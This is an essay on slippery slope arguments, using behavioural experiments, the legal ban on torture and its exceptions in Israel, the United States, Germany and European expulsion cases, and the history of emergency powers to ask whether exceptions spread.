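The yellow light is a good model of a vague exception, and the results give some support to the fear that officials will interpret such an exception too broadly. But the extra rule-breaking happened almost entirely on yellow. The instructions had shown participants which colours to expect, and those who knew a yellow phase was coming were no more likely to go through red. So the unclear part of the rule did not make people less likely to follow the clear part, at least among people who made a single decision in a task lasting a few minutes.

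In *Why people follow rules* (2025), Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo report similar experiments with more than 14,000 people. Between 55% and 70% followed an arbitrary, costly rule even though they were alone and anonymous and breaking it would have hurt nobody. Many people evidently have some respect for a rule simply because it is a rule, which gives some reason to hope that officials will keep a ban when nobody is watching.

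Molleman and colleagues put each person in only one situation, so they could not identify individuals who would always follow the rule. But anyone who would wait for green in every situation would also wait in the one where compliance was lowest, at 31%. So at most about three in ten of these participants were unconditional rule-followers, and possibly far fewer. A torture ban needs almost every interrogator to comply, so it cannot rely on respect for rules alone.

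Good examples may have more influence among people who feel close to one another. Cristina Bicchieri, Eugen Dimant, Simon Gächter and Daniele Nosenzo studied generous and selfish behaviour over repeated decisions in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, first circulated in 2020. Strangers copied those who broke the norm and ignored those who kept it, so compliance soon declined. Participants who identified with one another copied both, and the decline stopped. Police units and interrogation teams are usually close-knit, so whether a rule survives in them could depend on whether their respected members keep it.

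Judges extend an exception by deciding that a new case belongs with the old ones. Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford studied a simple version of this in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011). They found that people who have accepted a borderline item as a member of a category become more willing to accept similar items, and that people find a slippery slope argument stronger when its first and last steps are more alike. People therefore seem to judge these arguments partly by similarity, which does make a slide more likely. The findings also suggest that an exception for nuclear bombs would spread more easily to chemical weapons than to burglary.

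### Refusing to trade

Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for money or other ordinary benefits. An official who won't discuss what it would take to make him torture someone is treating the ban on torture as sacred. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two conflicting sacred values a tragic trade-off.

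In *The psychology of the unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator facing one of two decisions. In the taboo version, he had to choose between paying a million dollars for a young boy's liver transplant and spending the money on hospital equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he could save only one of two sick children. Participants were angrier at him in the taboo version. If he took a long time to decide, they judged him harshly even when he chose to save the boy. In the tragic version, they judged him more favorably if he took a long time.

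This is close to Anscombe's view that merely considering certain acts shows a corrupt mind, and the experiment indicates that many ordinary people react similarly. The reaction could help protect a ban, because an official has a reason not to raise the subject of torture if his colleagues would think less of him for it. An exception would weaken this protection, because the law would then require somebody to consider whether to torture. But supporters of the exception can describe the choice as a tragic one between a prisoner's rights and children's lives, and Tetlock's participants respected a person who agonised over that kind of choice.

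People also give up supposedly sacred values more easily than they say they will. In *How serious are expressions of protected values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner studied "protected values", their term for values that people say they would never trade. When they asked people to think of cases in which the benefits might be great enough, many changed their minds. People also relented when the harm was small or unlikely. The ticking-bomb case has the same effect on someone who has just said that torture is never acceptable. A survey can therefore find many absolutists or few, depending on whether it first prompts people to think of a hard case.

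In a real conflict, offers of money can have the opposite effect. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each deal required the participant's own side to give up something many of its people held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some participants saw only this deal, some saw it with an added material benefit, such as a large sum of money, and others saw a version in which the enemy also gave up something sacred.

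People who held the issue sacred reacted to the added benefit with more anger or disgust and were more willing to support violence against the deal. A painful symbolic concession by the other side reduced their opposition, even though it brought them nothing material. People who did not hold the issue sacred opposed the deal less when offered the added benefit, as an economist would expect.

The deals were hypothetical, but the participants had lived with the conflict for years, so this study is more relevant to politics than a game with dots. It suggests that advertising the benefits of an exception to a torture ban might make the ban's most committed supporters oppose the exception more strongly, and so make it less likely to spread. This would protect the ban only while enough people see it as sacred, and Pew's surveys suggest that many Americans don't.

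In *When rules are over-ruled* (2024), Sydney Levine and colleagues propose that people sometimes decide whether breaking a rule is acceptable by imagining what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. They call this virtual bargaining. In their experiments, participants judged stories in which someone offers a man money to damage the property of a neighbour he cannot reach. Suppose the damage would cost $200 to repair. The neighbour might well refuse if the offer were $250, but most neighbours would be delighted if it were $50,000, because the man could pay for the repairs and give them a large share of the rest. Participants' judgments followed this kind of reasoning, and Levine and colleagues argue that it explains them better than either fixed rules or a simple comparison of total costs and benefits.

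People who reason this way can make an exception without weakening the rule, because they have a test for the next case. They let the man damage the property for $50,000, but would still condemn him for doing it for fun or for keeping all the money. The test also gives them a reason to resist some exceptions that consequentialists would accept. A neighbour might agree to the damage in exchange for a new fence and a profit, but most innocent people would not agree to be tortured, whatever the police offered.

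The answer is less clear if people bargain before anyone knows who will be the victim. A million residents of a city might agree to let the police torture one of them to save the rest, since each would then have a much better chance of survival. Virtual bargaining could therefore support a ban or an exception, depending on when the imagined bargaining takes place.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman objects that some matters are not open to negotiation. Ginges and Atran's results support him, since someone who gets angrier as the offer improves is not behaving like someone waiting for a better price. Tetlock's results do too, because his participants objected to the administrator's deliberation as well as his choice. A defender of virtual bargaining can answer that people may have good reason to agree in advance not to bargain over certain things. A town might refuse to consider any offer for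 its children, because its people would be safer if nobody thought an offer worth making. This explains why a rule could be non-negotiable, but it doesn't describe what someone who is simply horrified is thinking.

### From a laboratory task to a law

Most of these experiments study people who break a rule or tolerate others breaking it. An official who uses a legal exception has permission, and parliament has debated in public what he may do. This openness might make a slide less likely, because people notice a new law more easily than a 40-cent rise in an estimate. It might also make a slide more likely, because seeing an act made legal can persuade people that it is acceptable, and learning of a colleague's secret bribe usually doesn't have that effect.

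Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what could make an exception spread. Participants in the traffic-light task have no training budget to defend, no precedent to follow and no voters to face after an attack. They cheat to earn a few pence, whereas an officer who exceeds his powers may believe he is saving lives and may find it much easier to excuse himself.

Researchers could test this more directly with the traffic light. They could tell one group to wait for green without exception, and tell another that a circle with a special mark may go through red. They could then see whether people without the mark go through red more often in the second group. Adding a third group with a vaguer exception, for people "in an urgent situation", would separate the effect of having an exception from the effect of having an unclear one.

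Even this experiment would need to be very large. Molleman and colleagues had about 200 people in each situation, which gives researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rule-breaking from 42% to 56%, but they would usually miss a rise to 45%. Much smaller changes could matter when the possible harm is routine torture. In the earlier calculation, an exception stopped being worthwhile once it raised the chance of routine torture by 1.24 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6.24%, researchers would need to compare about 5,400 governments with the exception and 5,400 without it, and the United Nations has only 193 members.

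## The ban on torture as a test of the argument

Several states that had promised never to torture have since come under pressure to do so, and they responded in different ways. Their responses can be compared, although researchers cannot run an experiment that assigns some governments to permit torture and others to forbid it.

The ban on torture is about as strict as a treaty can make it. Article 2(2) of the 1984 UN Convention against Torture (quoted in full in Buha's *Rule Utilitarian and Deontologist Perspectives on Comparisons of Torture and Killing*) says that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, and it names war, the threat of war, political instability and any other public emergency. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids inhuman and degrading treatment as well as torture. States may suspend some other Convention rights in an emergency,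 but not Article 3. Governments are most tempted to torture in emergencies, so a ban that lapsed during an emergency would fail prisoners when they most needed it.

The idea is older than the treaties. As Fried notes in *Heaven*, the code of war that Abraham Lincoln issued in 1863 allowed armies to kill out of military necessity but forbade torture to extort confessions. Its drafter, Francis Lieber, told his students that the whole world would condemn an army that tortured an enemy to learn an important secret.

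The two treaties differ in what they ban absolutely, and this later mattered a great deal. Article 2(2) of the UN convention mentions only torture, which the convention defines as the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, with official involvement, for purposes such as obtaining information. Lesser cruelty comes under a weaker article. A government can therefore try to escape the absolute ban by arguing that the pain it inflicts isn't severe. This argument helps less in Europe, where treatment that falls short of torture may still be banned as inhuman.

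Many governments that accept the ban break it. Amnesty International reported torture in at least 132 countries in 2003, and 146 countries had ratified the UN convention by May 2010. Buha also cites a 2002 study by Oona Hathaway, which found that countries that sign treaties against torture are no less likely to torture. This shows that a rule without exceptions isn't enough to stop torture. It doesn't prove that the ban has no effect, because some governments with bad records may sign to look better.

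### Permission beforehand or forgiveness afterwards

Dershowitz proposed torture warrants partly because he thought officials would torture in a ticking-bomb case whether or not it was legal. With a warrant, a judge outside the interrogation service would have to hear the evidence and approve the torture first, and there would be a record. The American judge Richard Posner also thought torture might occasionally be necessary, but he preferred to ban it outright and quietly overlook the rare justified breach, because he thought a regular procedure would make torture routine. The legal scholar Oren Gross wanted officials who broke the ban to admit it openly and let the public decide whether to forgive them.

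An officer who can't count on mercy should hesitate to torture, but if Posner's exceptions are secret, nobody can check how rare they are. Gross's proposal avoids this problem, but it depends on officials to confess to a serious crime and on voters to judge them strictly, which voters may be too frightened to do.

David Luban shares Henry Shue's doubt that real cases match the ticking-bomb story. Real prisoners usually know only fragments, and an organisation may change its plans once one of its members is captured. Buha counts seven judgments that officials have to get right, including whether the threat is imminent and whether they can tell a true answer from a false one. If each judgment has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 66% for the four in the earlier calculation to about 48% for seven.

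Shue and Luban also object to the institution that effective torture requires. A parliament that wanted torture available for a single emergency would have to employ interrogators, instructors and lawyers for years beforehand. Letting officers improvise, as supporters of an exception might suggest, would make torture less likely to work, and the case for the exception depends on its working.

Jeremy Waldron worried that an exception to the ban on torture would weaken the rest of the law. He called the ban an archetype, meaning a rule that stands for the spirit of a whole area of law, in this case the principle that the state doesn't rule people by brutality. Judges draw on the ban when they decide other cases. In 1952, when police had a suspect's stomach pumped to recover two capsules of morphine, the US Supreme Court threw out the evidence because the method was "too close to the rack and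 the screw". If torture were sometimes lawful, a method's resemblance to it would no longer be enough to rule the method out. The argument is plausible for courts that reason by analogy, but it is hard to test, because brutality may already have become acceptable in a country that legalises torture.

### An absolute law without absolute morality

McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, argues that the law should ban torture absolutely, but he rejects the view that torture is always morally wrong. He thinks people misread the ticking-bomb case when they treat torture only as the lesser evil. The bomber planted the bomb and refuses to say where it is, so he is responsible for the fact that somebody must suffer. McMahan concludes that the bomber is liable to be tortured, meaning that torture would not wrong him if it were necessary and proportionate, whether or not he deserves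 it.

On this account, the police could torture a terrorist to save even one innocent person from equally bad torture, but they could not torture his small child for that purpose, because the child has done nothing to lose his rights. This handles the child's case better than counting lives does, but only while the stakes are modest. McMahan thinks the child's right could be overridden if a million lives were at risk.

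McMahan argues that none of this should appear in the law. If it did, officials would judge their own cases, and governments would protect their own torturers. Torture has served unjust causes far more often than just ones, so anything that makes it easier will do more harm than good. The United States also could not allow itself an exception and still restrain others. McMahan compares the ban to effective gun control, under which a few people will be unable to defend themselves but everyone will be safer overall.

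McMahan also thinks a real ticking bomb needs no legal exception, because anyone facing one would torture despite their scruples. The ban may therefore seem to sacrifice little, but officers who wrongly believe they face a ticking bomb will break the law just as readily. The ban has to prevent torture mainly by ensuring beforehand that officers have no training, equipment or orders for it, so McMahan wants states to give up all three.

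### Why not forbid all killing by the state?

Critics of the ban point out that states already kill people legally. States fight wars, some execute criminals, and many let police shoot dangerous suspects who flee. Officials make mistakes in all three, and any of these practices could expand. If the risk of error and expansion is enough to forbid torture absolutely, the same reasoning seems to forbid all killing by the state, which harms its victims even more.

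Shue set out a version of this argument in 1978 to answer it. The argument assumes that if a greater harm is sometimes permissible, a lesser one must be too. Someone who thinks the kind of act matters can reject that assumption. A soldier in combat can shoot back or surrender, while a prisoner in an interrogation room is already helpless. But a condemned man strapped to a table is also helpless, so anyone who relies on this difference should oppose the death penalty as well.

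People who defend the ban by its results need a different answer. Buha argues that interrogators find it unusually hard to discover their mistakes, since they often can't tell whether a prisoner is lying or has nothing to say. A police shooting also leaves a body for a coroner to examine, while McMahan notes that the torture methods democracies prefer leave no marks. Permission to kill can also be narrowed, as it was in 1985, when the US Supreme Court ended a rule that let police in some states shoot any fleeing felon and limited them to suspects who posed a serious danger. The parity objection succeeds against anyone who thinks exceptions always grow, but it is weaker against someone who argues that an exception for torture would be especially hard to monitor.

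### Israel's permitted "moderate" pressure

Israel is the clearest example of a democracy that authorised an exception and later withdrew the authority. In 1987 a commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, reported that General Security Service interrogators had been using physical pressure on suspects for years and lying about it in court. The commission condemned the lying but concluded that the criminal-law defence of necessity could justify "a moderate measure of physical pressure", and it put the permitted methods in a secret annex.

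Israel's State Comptroller later examined the years 1988 to 1992 and found that interrogators had broken the commission's guidelines, severely and systematically in one Gaza facility. By 1998, an exception defended with the example of a ticking bomb had become close to normal procedure. The Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem estimated that year that the service was torturing at least 850 Palestinians a year, about 85% of those it interrogated.

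It is less clear how much of this the exception caused. Interrogators were using force before 1987, and the first Palestinian uprising began within weeks of the report, bringing far more prisoners. The commission may have made it easier to expand the use of force, but that use would probably have grown somewhat without it.

In September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, held that the security service had no legal authority to shake suspects violently or tie them in painful positions. The necessity defence could not authorise a method in advance, but it could still protect an individual interrogator who was later charged, and the attorney general could set out when he would not prosecute. The judges added that the danger might count as imminent even if a bomb would not go off for days or weeks.

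Torture seems to have become much rarer. In 2002 *Haaretz* quoted an official who said the service had used exceptional methods on 90 Palestinians since the judgment. A security official and a human rights group may count differently, but 90 in nearly three years is far fewer than 850 in one, and the second uprising had begun in the meantime. If the figures are even roughly right, an exception can be rolled back while the threat is growing.

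The court then widened the defence that remained. In 2017 it refused to order a criminal investigation into the interrogation of Assad Abu Ghosh. It rejected his lawyers' objection that interrogators consulted their superiors under internal guidelines before using force, which made the defence much like permission given in advance. In 2018 it ruled against Firas Tbeish, whom the service suspected of involvement with hidden weapons rather than with a bomb about to explode. The judges held that the need to act had to be immediate, but the attack did not.

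This is the kind of slide lawyers predict, since each ruling relied on words in an earlier one. It also shows that the prospect of a trial deters officials less when they can count on forgiveness. By 2018 the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel had recorded more than a thousand complaints against interrogators since 2001, and none had led to a prosecution. An interrogator who knew this had little reason to fear that he would have to plead necessity in court.

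### How American lawyers redefined torture

Bush administration lawyers interpreted the federal law against torture narrowly, and the administration never asked Congress for an exception. On 1 August 2002, Jay Bybee of the Justice Department signed a memorandum on the law, largely written by John Yoo. They advised that physical pain was "severe" only if it matched the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death, wording Yoo had borrowed from a law on medical benefits. Mental suffering had to last for months or years. In a second memorandum of the same date, the department approved ten methods for use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a person's covered face so that he feels he is drowning.

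In the first memorandum, the lawyers also argued for exceptions, claiming that an interrogator might plead necessity and that Congress could not restrict the president's conduct of a war. But the narrow definition of torture made these exceptions largely unnecessary, because nobody needed an exception for waterboarding if it wasn't torture. President Bush could say in 2005 that the United States did not torture, and the ban remained formally absolute.

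McMahan helps explain why a government would choose this route. Nobody thinks twisting an arm should be forbidden whatever the stakes, so an absolutist has to limit the definition of torture to pain severe enough that every instance is plausibly unforgivable. McMahan calls the memorandum's definition "preposterous", but he thinks every absolutist faces a similar difficulty, because pain just below the line is hardly different from pain just above it. A rule with no exceptions may therefore create more pressure to define the forbidden act narrowly than a flexible rule would.

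The methods permitted by redefining torture spread quickly. The second memorandum was written on the assumption that interrogators would not repeat the methods much, yet they waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, the CIA eventually used its "enhanced" methods on at least 39 prisoners and paid about $81 million to the company of the two psychologists who had designed them. Shue and Luban had warned about this sort of institution. In December 2002 the defence secretary approved harsh methods for Guantánamo, and the Senate Armed Services Committee later traced their spread to Afghanistan and Iraq.

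Fried sees this as evidence against torture warrants. The CIA's methods were approved at the highest levels of government, which he considers harder to obtain than a magistrate's signature, and the practice spread anyway. Dershowitz could answer that officials who feared another attack were approving their own side's requests, and that an outside judge might have refused. The episode is a better test of permission from within the executive than of permission from a court. The invasion of Iraq and the fear that followed the September 2001 attacks would also have increased abuse under almost any rule.

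Reversing the redefinition took more than a decade. The Justice Department withdrew the first memorandum in 2004, after it leaked, and dropped the comparison with organ failure. But the department stated in a footnote to the replacement that the methods already approved would still be lawful, and it approved them again in new memoranda in 2005. President Obama ended the programme in January 2009 by restricting all interrogators to the methods in an army manual, and Congress put that restriction into law in 2015. American law is now stricter than it was in 2001, so the redefinition was not permanent. However, no official stood trial for using the approved methods, and future interrogators may take that into account as well as the statute.

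### A police threat in Frankfurt

Germany faced a case close to the philosophers' example in 2002. Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped Jakob von Metzler, the eleven-year-old son of a Frankfurt banker, and collected a ransom. After his arrest he would not say where the boy was. Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of police, ordered an officer to threaten him with considerable pain, and Gäfgen gave the location within about ten minutes. The police had the right man and he told them the truth, but he had killed the boy on the day of the kidnapping.

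A German court convicted Daschner and the officer in 2004 but gave them only suspended fines, of €10,800 and €3,600. It recognised that they had been trying to save a child. This is roughly what some defenders of an absolute ban recommend, which is to convict those who break it and then show them mercy. Gäfgen, who was serving a life sentence for murder, complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

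In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the Court's Grand Chamber held that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not torture, and that neither Gäfgen's conduct nor the danger to the child could justify it. It also found that Germany had not done enough to put the violation right, because the fines were almost token and Daschner had later received a senior post. The judges treated very light punishment as a failure to uphold the ban, though they did not say that a court may never show mercy. Gäfgen's conviction stood because he had confessed again at his trial.

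Here the ban held in form and mostly in substance. Neither the German courts nor parliament later created an exception for kidnappings. Daschner had recorded his order in the police file, so prosecutors could act on it, as they seldom could in Israel or over the CIA's secret prisons. The case fits Gross's idea that an official who breaks the rule should do so where others can judge him, though one case can't show that openness preserved the ban.

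### Europe's dispute over expulsion

The latest pressure on Article 3 concerns people a state wants to send to another country. Since *Soering* (1989), the European Court has held that a state breaks Article 3 if it sends someone to a country where he faces a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the Court refused to weigh that risk against the danger the person posed.

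Mavronicola's *Absoluteness affirmed and absoluteness denied* (2026) describes how such weighing has nevertheless kept returning. In two extradition cases in 2012, judges reaffirmed that the ban was absolute, then added that treatment that would break it at home might not be severe enough to block an extradition. The Grand Chamber rejected this double standard in 2022 but made it harder for people facing life imprisonment abroad to prove their case. Mavronicola accepts that severity depends on the circumstances. A night on a concrete floor, for example, may be inhuman for a sick child and merely unpleasant for a healthy adult. She objects to counting the government's wish to expel someone among those circumstances.

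In 2025 the leaders of nine countries complained in a letter that the Court was making it harder to deport foreign criminals. The Brussels Times' *Council of Europe adopts declaration one year after De Wever letter* lists Poland, Latvia and Lithuania among the signatories. That December, 27 states called for Article 3 to be limited to "the most serious issues". All 46 members of the Council of Europe then agreed on a declaration in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026. According to Euronews (2026), it describes the ban as absolute but the minimum severity of inhuman or degrading treatment as "relative".

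The declaration isn't binding, but ILPA (2026), an association of British immigration lawyers, objected that it encouraged judges to raise the threshold of severity to avoid "unnecessary constraints" on expulsion. Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, read it more calmly, as a mixture of restraint and continuity. He predicted that the first real test would be three pending cases about the border with Belarus. He expected the argument to be about what the right requires, because nobody can justify a breach of an absolute right.

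The Court decided those cases on 24 November 2026. Since 2021 Belarus had been trying to destabilise neighbouring countries by helping migrants cross into them, which the judges called "instrumentalisation of migration". People from Afghanistan, Iraq and Cuba complained that Poland, Latvia and Lithuania had sent them back to Belarus without considering their requests for protection. Heri (2026) reports in *On Instrumentalizing Migration* that the Court said Article 3 remained absolute "even in the most difficult circumstances".

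It then reduced what border guards must do to comply. A state that returns an asylum seeker to a third country without examining his claim must normally first check that he can get a proper asylum procedure there. In *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), its summary of the judgments for the press, the Court explains that guards need not check this when Belarus is using migrants in this way. They must instead look for people with evident vulnerabilities, such as children or the sick, and for people with a specific basis for claiming that return would evidently expose them to immediate danger. People in the second group must provide evidence, though the judges promised to consider how hard it is to gather.

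The results followed these categories. The Court found violations for one Afghan, whose removal it had already ordered Poland to halt, and for the Iraqi children and the relatives accompanying them. It found none for the other adults in the Latvian case or, by eleven votes to six, for the Cubans in Lithuania. Lithuania had given the Cubans refugee status in 2023. This shows that people whom guards may turn away without an asylum check can have good claims, though it doesn't prove that the Cubans were in danger in Belarus.

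Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026) called the judgments "a devastating blow" to legal certainty and human rights at the borders. Schmalz (2026), in *Nur ausnahmsweise statt absolut* ("only exceptionally instead of absolutely"), considers the reasoning doubtful and expects disastrous consequences. The Court can fairly reply that states still may not knowingly return anyone to a real risk of torture. But that ban protects people only if someone has to find out whether the risk exists, and the judges weakened that duty for most healthy adults. The majority also narrowed the territory in which the Convention applies. Zaruchas (2026) explains in *A Passive Trap* that the majority, over the dissent of four judges, treated Polish guards as merely passive when they stopped people from crossing at unauthorised points.

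The governments' campaign may have influenced the Court, but the timing doesn't show whether it did. The applicants had complained years before the 2025 letter, and Belarus had created a new kind of problem, which the judges expressly distinguished from ordinary migration crises. Whether the judges extend the reduced duty to other cases will depend on how they respond when another government says that a hostile neighbour, or a smuggling network with that neighbour's help, is sending people to its border.

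## Emergency powers and whether they recede

In September 2021, while migrants gathered at its border with Belarus, Poland declared a state of emergency along the frontier and kept journalists and aid workers out. The Polish constitution allows only one extension of such an emergency, so it ended within three months. By then parliament had passed an ordinary law that let the interior minister close the border zone by regulation, so the government kept the main emergency power after the emergency ended. In 2024 a new government, led by the old one's opponents, used that power to close part of the zone again.

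The treaties allow no exception to the ban on torture, but they let states suspend most other rights temporarily. Emergencies therefore test the slippery slope argument in a different way, by showing whether states restore those rights afterward.

### How a state suspends rights

In a state of emergency, the executive may do things that the law normally forbids, such as ruling by decree or detaining people without charge. Nine in ten national constitutions provide for states of emergency, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024), and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019. The constitutional provisions usually state who may declare an emergency, on what grounds, and which powers the government gains. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (2025), a report by Binder, Cerna and colleagues for the International Law Association, found that governments had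 declared emergencies over wars, coups, terrorism, organised crime, disasters, economic crises and migration.

A state that declares an emergency at home must still meet all its duties under human-rights treaties unless it makes a derogation, a formal and temporary suspension of some of them. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, the emergency must threaten the life of the nation and the government must proclaim it officially. The government may suspend rights only as far as the situation strictly requires, may not discriminate on grounds such as race or religion, and must notify the other parties. The European and American conventions have similar rules. In 2022 Moldova derogated from the European convention over a shortage of natural gas.

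Each treaty also lists non-derogable rights, which a state may not suspend even then. The table shows when a state may suspend some of the main rights.

| Right | UN covenant | European Convention | American Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from torture and slavery | Never | Never | Never |
| No punishment under retroactive laws | Never | Never | Never |
| Life | Never | Only for deaths from lawful acts of war | Never |
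| Freedom of conscience and religion | Never | In an emergency | Never |
| Taking part in government | In an emergency | In an emergency | Never |
| Liberty, free speech and assembly | In an emergency | In an emergency | In an emergency |

The lists set a few absolute prohibitions inside a system of exceptions, but in practice these absolute, or non-derogable, rights depend on others that a state may suspend. After the attempted coup of July 2016, the Turkish government let police hold suspects for up to thirty days without judicial review. A suspect beaten during that time could not report it to a judge. Binder and colleagues report that governments rarely announce that they intend to restrict non-derogable rights, but that officials violate them anyway, through excessive force, brutal interrogations and harsh detention. The American Convention partly addresses this by also making the court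 procedures that protect these rights non-derogable. In 1987 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that these procedures include habeas corpus, the right to have a judge decide whether a detention is lawful.

### Who should control the exception

Lawyers disagree about how a constitution should handle emergencies. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) describes a strict view, that judges should enforce the ordinary limits throughout. Supporters think the ordinary law already allows for danger, since police may, for example, enter a house without a warrant to stop a murder. The US Supreme Court took the strict view in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), when it condemned the military trial of a civilian during the Civil War. The Cold War offers some support too. American communists had links to a hostile superpower with nuclear weapons, yet no president called them "enemy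 combatants" to deny them ordinary trials (Ackerman, 2004, *The Emergency Constitution*).

Posner and Vermeule prefer accommodation, under which judges relax the constitution's limits and largely defer to the executive until the danger passes. (Eric Posner is the son of the judge who wanted to overlook rare breaches of the torture ban.) They argue that the executive knows more about the threat than a court does and can act faster. They also doubt that law can protect people from their own panic, since legislators and judges panic too.

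Oren Gross agrees that governments will do what they think necessary, but he doesn't want judges to approve it. As with torture, he thinks officials who break the law in an emergency should admit it and let the public judge them. Voters might remove them, a jury might acquit them, or a legislature might indemnify them. Abraham Lincoln did something like this in 1861. He suspended habeas corpus while Congress was away and defended himself to Congress when it met. Congress approved his military orders that summer, and in 1863 it authorised him to suspend habeas corpus.

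Gross's model is attractive because it keeps the emergency out of the law. When the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944, Justice Robert Jackson dissented partly for this reason. A military order would end with the war, he wrote, but a ruling that justified the order "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later governments to pick up.

In the sixteenth century, Niccolò Machiavelli warned that if people get used to breaking the law for good purposes, others will soon break it for bad ones on the same pretext. He thought a republic should have a legal remedy for every emergency. Voters may also be too lenient in judging extra-legal action. In 1942, for example, most Americans would probably have ratified the removal of their Japanese neighbours.

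Ackerman wants a law that gives the government strong powers for a short time after a serious attack and makes them steadily harder to renew. The powers would serve mainly to reassure the public and prevent a second strike. He sympathises with people who would protect every right at all times, but he expects voters to abandon them after such an attack. He fears a cycle in which each attack brings harsher laws that fail to stop the next one. He thinks even four or five attacks on the scale of September 2001 could devastate civil liberties by 2050.

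| Stage of the emergency | Approval the government needs |
|---|---|
| First week or so | None |
| Next two months | A majority of the legislature |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each further two months | 80% |

South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension takes a majority and later ones take 60%.

Ackerman's rising majorities could have shortened Turkey's emergency, which began in 2016 and lasted two years. The governing party and its nationalist allies held about 65% of the seats when it began, so they could have extended it for about four months but would then have needed opposition votes to reach 70%. President Erdoğan's government used the two years to hold a referendum that gave the presidency much greater powers. But four months would still have been long enough for tens of thousands of the dismissals it ordered.

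The Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff tries to combine the legal and moral sides of the problem. *The Ethics of Emergency* (Ignatieff, 2004) argues that a democracy may detain suspects without trial as a "lesser evil" if this makes people safer. But detainees must keep access to lawyers and judges, the power must have a sunset clause that ends it on a set date unless renewed, and the government must treat the detention as a wrong. Ignatieff contrasts this with Richard Posner's view that the US government was right to err on the side of caution when it interned people of Japanese descent in 1942. Posner leaves out the harm to the more than 100,000 people interned, most of them citizens, none of whom turned out to be dangerous.

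This is threshold deontology applied to civil liberties. The official's regret does not help the prisoner, just as Johnson's tragic remorse does not help the bystander. The expiry date and the judge do offer protection, and Ackerman wants both for other reasons.

### The ratchet

The main argument for strictness is that emergency powers work like a ratchet, expanding in each crisis and never fully returning to their earlier level. Posner and Vermeule object that nobody has explained why the powers can expand but not contract. Voters who can pass a law when frightened should be able to repeal it once they are calm. Posner and Vermeule also find it implausible that people would keep agreeing to "temporary" powers that always became permanent, since people would foresee this and object.

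American history gives them some support. In 1918 a court sentenced the socialist leader Eugene Debs to ten years in prison for a speech against the war. Americans could criticise their government much more freely in 2000 than in 1918, despite the Second World War and the Cold War. Some powers have even become narrower than before. In 1950 Congress authorised the government to detain probable spies and saboteurs during an "internal security emergency". No president used this power, and in 1971 Congress repealed it and prohibited the detention of any citizen without an act of Congress.

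A supermajority rule can keep an emergency power in force after most legislators have come to oppose it. Suppose a legislature needs 60% of votes to change any law, as the US Senate does in practice for most bills. Normally 45% of members favour a new detention power. After an attack, 70% do, and it passes. A year later, support is back to 45%. Now 55% of members want to repeal the power, but they need 60%, so it stays. This can happen even if every member is rational and no longer afraid.

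A sunset clause shifts the advantage to the power's opponents, because once the power expires, its supporters need 60% to renew it and have only 45%. The clause also resolves the objection that people would foresee the power becoming permanent, since members who want it for one year can vote for it without trusting their successors to repeal it. But if renewal takes only a simple majority, the clause may do little against a government that controls parliament.

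The same obstacles can preserve good reforms, a point that became important in Posner and Vermeule's exchange with another American law professor, Tushnet (2004). In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, Tushnet agreed that the evidence for ratchets was weak, but thought Posner and Vermeule had misunderstood what emergencies do. He argued that opposition usually holds back officials who already want more control over the public. An attack weakens that opposition, so the officials can pass what they wanted all along, and they have a reason to exaggerate the threat while the chance lasts.

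Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, accepted most of this and added that emergencies make good changes possible too. Americans owe the abolition of slavery to the Civil War and Social Security to the Great Depression. Wars have often led countries to extend the vote, because soldiers could demand it in return for fighting. Posner and Vermeule saw no reason to think politicians are more cynical in a crisis than at other times.

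This is a good reply to anyone who thinks crises always produce bad laws, but it works less well against the ratchet claim, because every one of these changes outlasted its emergency. Social security survived the Depression partly because millions of people came to rely on it, and a new security agency's employees and contractors can come to rely on it in a similar way. Emergency powers can therefore last as reforms do, and the remaining dispute is about which ones last.

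Posner and Vermeule assume that a government weighs security against liberty on behalf of everyone. The civil liberties lawyer David Cole replies that the majority usually gets the security while a minority loses the liberty, so voters have little reason to correct a mistake. Governments often start with foreigners, who cannot vote, and later extend the same treatment to citizens. Ignatieff quotes a similar remark by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that the trade is between our security and their liberty.

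Cole also defends the courts. He grants that judges often defer to the government during a crisis, but thinks their later rulings limit what it can do in the next one. By 2001 the Supreme Court had made it almost impossible to imprison someone for a speech like Debs's, and the Bush administration didn't try. These rulings partly explain the history that Posner and Vermeule rely on. Free speech recovered after 1918 because lawyers and judges made it harder to restrict, which is some evidence for strict enforcement.

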